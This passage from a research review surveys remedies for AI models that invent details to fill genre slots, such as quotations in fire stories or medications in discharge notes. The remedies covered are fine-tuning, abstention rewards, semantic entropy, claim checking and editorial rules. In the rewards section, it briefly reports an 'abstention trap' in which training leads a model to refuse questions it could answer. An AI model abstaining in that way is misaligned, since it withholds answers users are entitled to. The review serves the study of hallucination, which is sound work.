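| No extra training | 21 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' instructions | 50 | 7 |
| Drafts revised after a detector's warnings | 17 | 5 |
| Trained to prefer revised drafts | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning on clinicians' texts more than doubled the additions and barely changed the contradictions. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11 and invented medications from 1 to 8. This pattern is expected with source-reference divergence, because the clinicians knew things about their patients that were not in the account of the stay. The fine-tuned model's texts were also rated more fluent, which would make the errors harder to notice.

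The method in the last row of the table trains the model differently. A detector compares the medical terms in a draft with those in the record and flags any that lack support. The model then revises the draft, and these steps repeat until the detector finds nothing or the program reaches a limit. Training on pairs of first drafts and their revisions makes the model more likely to write texts like the revisions. This removed two thirds of the additions but none of the contradictions. Relevance ratings rose, so the model probably wasn't just leaving things out, though nobody counted omissions.

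Discharge instructions call for conditions, procedures and medications, so these results are close to a test of empty slots. But the researchers didn't list which slots each record left empty, so we can't calculate an invention rate. The test set is also small, with 20 patients' records according to *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), which introduced it.

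Cleaning data by hand takes expert time, but a program may do nearly as well. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) compared the two for a system that answers product questions and found similar factual accuracy, though the automatically cleaned data led to longer answers.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies a different kind of cleaning, which fits the fine-tuning examples to facts the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning new facts makes a model hallucinate more, and this method addresses that problem. It would help less with the Dock Street story, because a newspaper's training examples could contain only facts the model knows and still teach it that fire stories quote the fire chief.

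### Training with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The scoring rule determines whether the model can learn to abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a case where one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know". If both score −1, training can't favour the honest one, but if abstaining scores 0, training favours it over the wrong answer.

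*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for a wrong answer adjustable. A larger penalty raises the guessing threshold that Kalai and colleagues describe. The paper suggests a penalty of 1 point for homework help and 100 points for medical diagnosis, which gives thresholds of 50% and 99%.

Rewards for abstaining can go wrong. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many sets of answers include wrong ones and abstentions but no correct one. Abstaining then always scores highest in those sets, and the model may start abstaining even on questions it could have learned to answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) guards against this by giving "No Answer" full marks if the question has no answer and nothing if it has one. The model therefore loses points both for inventing an answer and for leaving an answerable question blank.

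*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the clearest figures. Its training method gives a response one point if a check against retrieved documents finds no errors, and none otherwise. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, did so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about little-known facts. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Per 100 questions, that works out to about 18 correct answers instead of 22, and 27 wrong ones instead of nearly 78.

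But in all of these tests the model is asked a question, so the missing item is always one that somebody requested. The closest case to an empty slot in a template is in *Winning Big with Small Models*, which trained models to answer "I don't know" when the search had failed to find the relevant text. A model that has learned to abstain in one format may not do so in another, as happened with GPT-5.5 in PhantomFill. Usman's suggested explanation is that developers train compliance with a format as a hard constraint and abstention only as a soft preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. In a news story, abstaining usually means leaving out a sentence, which these rewards for "I don't know" don't cover.

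Rewards for longer texts come closer to this. A program splits the text into claims and checks each one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims at two quantities:

precision = true claims in the text ÷ all claims in the text

recall = relevant facts that the text includes ÷ all relevant facts

The padded Dock Street draft contains the note's five facts and eight unsupported claims. If a claim counts as true only when the note supports it, the draft has a precision of 5/13, or 38%, and a recall of 100%. The 16-word brief scores 100% on both. Precision alone is a bad target because a model can reach 100% by writing one sentence that the note supports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding factuality alone can have unintended results.

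However, rewarding recall can lead the model to follow the template again. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards answers for covering a checklist based on the question and, when available, a reference text or source document. Suppose the checklist for the Dock Street story came from the newspaper's final article, which added the cause, the damage, the owner, a quotation and some background to the reporter's note. The honest brief would cover five of the ten items, and the model could raise its score only by guessing the other five. A checklist drawn from the note avoids this problem.

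Slow checking is another difficulty. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that VeriScore, a standard checking program, can take several minutes to verify a single response, and training requires many responses. None of these reward schemes appears to have been tested on cases where the genre was the only reason to supply the missing detail.

### Semantic entropy

When nobody has a reliable source to check against, a program can look for details that change each time the model writes. This is the idea behind semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues. It works in three steps:

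1. Ask the model for the same thing several times, usually about ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go in one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are.

If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

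SE = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

A high value means that the model gives many different answers, which suggests it is guessing. Two whole news stories rarely mean exactly the same thing, so for a news story the program has to compare one detail at a time. Suppose the model drafts the Dock Street story ten times:

| Detail | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fire chief's name, different in every draft | Ten groups of one | 2.30 |
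| Fire chief's name, "Marsh" in seven drafts | One of seven, three of one | 0.94 |
| "The cause is under investigation", in ten wordings | One group of ten | 0 |
| Two engines responded | One group of ten | 0 |

In the first row, each group has a share of 0.1, so the entropy is −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1, which equals ln 10. In the third row, a single group has a share of 1, so the entropy is zero because ln 1 is zero. The method catches the invented name, but it gives the invented investigation the same score as the two engines, which do appear in the note.

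This suggests that semantic entropy should miss a template-driven invention when the genre supplies a stock filler as well as a slot, such as "unchanged" in an X-ray report. It should catch invented next opponents in basketball reports, because there are 29 to choose from. If eight of ten drafts each named a different opponent and two named none, the entropy would be 2.16. In an invented quotation from a fire chief, it could catch the name, which changes between drafts, but miss the praise for the crew for containing the fire, which appears in every draft.

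Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on genre slots, but researchers have measured how often wrong answers agree with one another. In the broadest test, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (*From Tokens to Semantics*, 2026) sampled answers from four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of tasks. The share of hallucinated cases in which every answer fell into one group ranged from 39% to 99%. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

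The 99% result comes from summaries of made-up financial texts with similar names and figures, and it may reflect the grouping method as much as the model. Pawar and colleagues converted the answers to lists of numbers and grouped them by similarity. Two long summaries that differ in one figure can score as nearly identical. Ten drafts that each name a different fire chief might also end up in one group, and the check would then miss even the invented name.

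*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a stricter figure that doesn't depend on grouping answers. In about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on a reading test, all ten answers were identical. The model's true share of consistent errors must be at least this high, since answers can mean the same thing in different words.

One of the task sets used by Pawar and colleagues contains something like an empty slot. Its questions about regulatory filings each have several parts, and the final part deliberately has no answer. Semantic entropy scored 62% on this set for GPT-5.4, but with only 30 questions that is hardly distinguishable from chance. As in PhantomFill, the questions ask for the missing item.

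In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the semantic entropy of false claims in long answers by four small Qwen3 models. When several false claims came in a row, the later ones had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first and were nearly four times as numerous. Checking only high-entropy details might therefore catch an invented name, such as Chief Marsh, but miss the statement attributed to that person.

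The detectors also tend to flag honest answers. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on uncertainty. When the models were free to say "I don't know", the detectors gave those admissions their highest suspicion scores. They also missed 50.4% of the wrong answers that persisted under every rewording, though results varied greatly between methods. Detectors that used the model's internal activity caught persistent errors better than those that relied on its words.

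Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a news story has many details to compare. The paper's method needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

### Checking claims, quotations and citations

If the source is available, a program can compare the finished text with it directly. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which language models split a summary into independent facts and then check whether the source supports each one. "The cause is under investigation" fails this check if the source doesn't support it, even if it is true and every draft contains it.

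On 100 claims from summaries, people agreed with the program's verdict 91% of the time. This doesn't show what share of unsupported additions the program catches, which is the figure that matters for empty slots. If only 9% of the claims were unsupported, a program that approved everything would also score 91%. The checker was GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better.

Splitting the text into claims can also hide an invention. A program might extract "the fire caused an estimated $400,000 in losses" as one claim and never check whether anyone made an estimate. If it separates all 13 claims in the Dock Street draft, the check takes about 14 calls to a model, which is little computation for one article but a lot for thousands of training examples.

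Such programs are usually judged against human evaluations, which have gaps too. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Twenty-seven did not report how well annotators agreed with one another, and only eight gave all ten details that the reviewers considered essential.

A quotation is much easier to check, because a program can search the source for its exact words. The Dock Street note contains no quotations, so any quotation in the story fails this check. The same search would have exposed the paraphrases in the retracted Ars Technica article, since the engineer's blog post was available. The search can't detect a real quotation that is attributed to the wrong person or taken out of context. It also wrongly flags quotations that a reporter has translated or shortened, and it requires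 a transcript of any interview.

Checking a citation means confirming that the cited work exists and then that it supports the claim, but many programs do only the first step. Ravichander and colleagues asked models for scientific references to support false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus, then looked up each title in the Semantic Scholar index. This is close to an empty slot, because a false claim may have no real paper behind it, although the prompt does ask for one. The lookup catches invented titles but accepts a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim, just as it would accept Gemini's link to the wrong video in the broadcasters' audit. Catching these mismatches requires reading the cited work, which takes about as much work as claim-by-claim checking.

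*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares deleting the unsupported claims a program finds with replacing or rewriting them. Deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting but sometimes removed supported material from the same sentence. In one replacement, the program swapped an unsupported remark about a restaurant's ambiance for a sentence from the source about the menu. This filled the gap but changed the subject, an error that a template might encourage.

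### Does the checker share the writer's expectations?

A model trained on thousands of news stories about fires may treat an investigation as implied by the fire. A checking model trained on the same stories could approve the sentences that the writing model is most likely to invent. A checker from a different company may not help much, since all large models learn from similar collections of news.

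The judge affects the result. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, three models judged the same rewritten answers. Rewriting reduced the share with hallucinations by 28.4 percentage points according to Qwen, 20.9 according to Llama and only 1.5 according to Gemma. These differences don't show that a judge favours models from its own family. To test that, researchers would have to pair writers and judges from several families in every combination and compare the verdicts with human judgements.

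The two judges in PhantomFill came from different families and agreed 93% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. From these figures, chance agreement works out to about 82%, which is high because most verdicts fell into the same category. Neither figure measures how the judges handled stock phrases specifically.

Chakrabarti's main experiment tests a different remedy. As a weaker model writes, a program compares its word predictions with those of a stronger model. Where the predictions differ sharply, the program makes the weaker model less likely to choose the words on which they differ most. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. It should do little about "The cause is under investigation", however, because both models would probably rate that sentence as likely. This is also a prediction,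 which a fire-story experiment could test by counting stock and unusual inventions separately.

A checker that has to copy the supporting words from the source should be less likely to accept an invented detail just because it is plausible. For example, fires usually lead to investigations, but if a report adds an investigation that the source note doesn't mention, the note has no sentence for the checker to copy.

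### What editors have to check

Hagar and colleagues call it standard advice to verify everything against the source documents. They add three questions for journalists that fit the errors they found in the TikTok study: whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, who made the claim, and whether the text supports the model's description of the document. They also recommend tools that attach a source passage to every claim.

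Their further suggestion that names and facts are "likely accurate" is risky to apply outside that study. An editor who followed it would have trusted the three professors in the Berlingske article. Quotations also need a separate check, even when the rest of the text looks sound.

There is little evidence on whether editorial rules work. Berlingske had rules on AI and Rosenbaum's book went through five rounds of editing, yet invented material was published in both. But such cases become public only when a check fails or nobody makes one. Hagar and colleagues did not test their recommendations. A newsroom could test them by planting invented details in drafts and counting how many its editors find with and without a rule that every quotation needs a recording, transcript or document.

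### Ranking the remedies

The table includes changes to formats and prompts as well as training and checking methods. It ranks them only by the evidence that they prevent or catch inventions in empty slots, so a method near the bottom may reduce other errors well.

| Remedy | Acts on | Evidence for empty slots |
|---|---|---|
| Program that drops a sentence when its data field is empty | Slot | Strong by design, but only for routine stories with structured data |
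| Removing comparisons from X-ray reports | Slot | Strong for one slot: "unchanged" fell from 73% of reports to 0.03% |
| Escape value in a data field | Slot | Strong for GPT-5.5 (100% to 0%), poor for most open-weight models |
| Instruction not to infer | Slot | Mixed: 39% to 4% in prose, no effect on required fields in four of six models |
| Training on revisions guided by a detector | Finished text, then the model | Moderate: additions fell from 21 to 7, but nobody listed the empty slots |
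| Steering a model away from comparisons | Slot | Moderate: the score for references to the past fell by a fifth |
| Adding the missing data | Knowledge | Moderate: basketball reports became more accurate, with no separate figure for the next game |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Finished text | Indirect: 91% agreement with people on summaries, catch rate for empty slots unknown |
| Asking the user | Knowledge | Indirect: drafts contained more of the facts, but nobody counted inventions |
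| Rewards for abstention or supported claims | Knowledge | Weak: fewer wrong answers to questions, no test of unrequested details |
| Semantic entropy | Finished text | Weak: probably misses stock fillers |
| Matching quotations and looking up citations | Finished text | Untested on genre slots, though an exact search must expose a quotation that isn't in the source |
| Placeholders | Slot | No published error rates |
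| Fitting fine-tuning examples to what the model knows | Knowledge | None |
| Editorial rules | Finished text | Individual cases, mostly failures |
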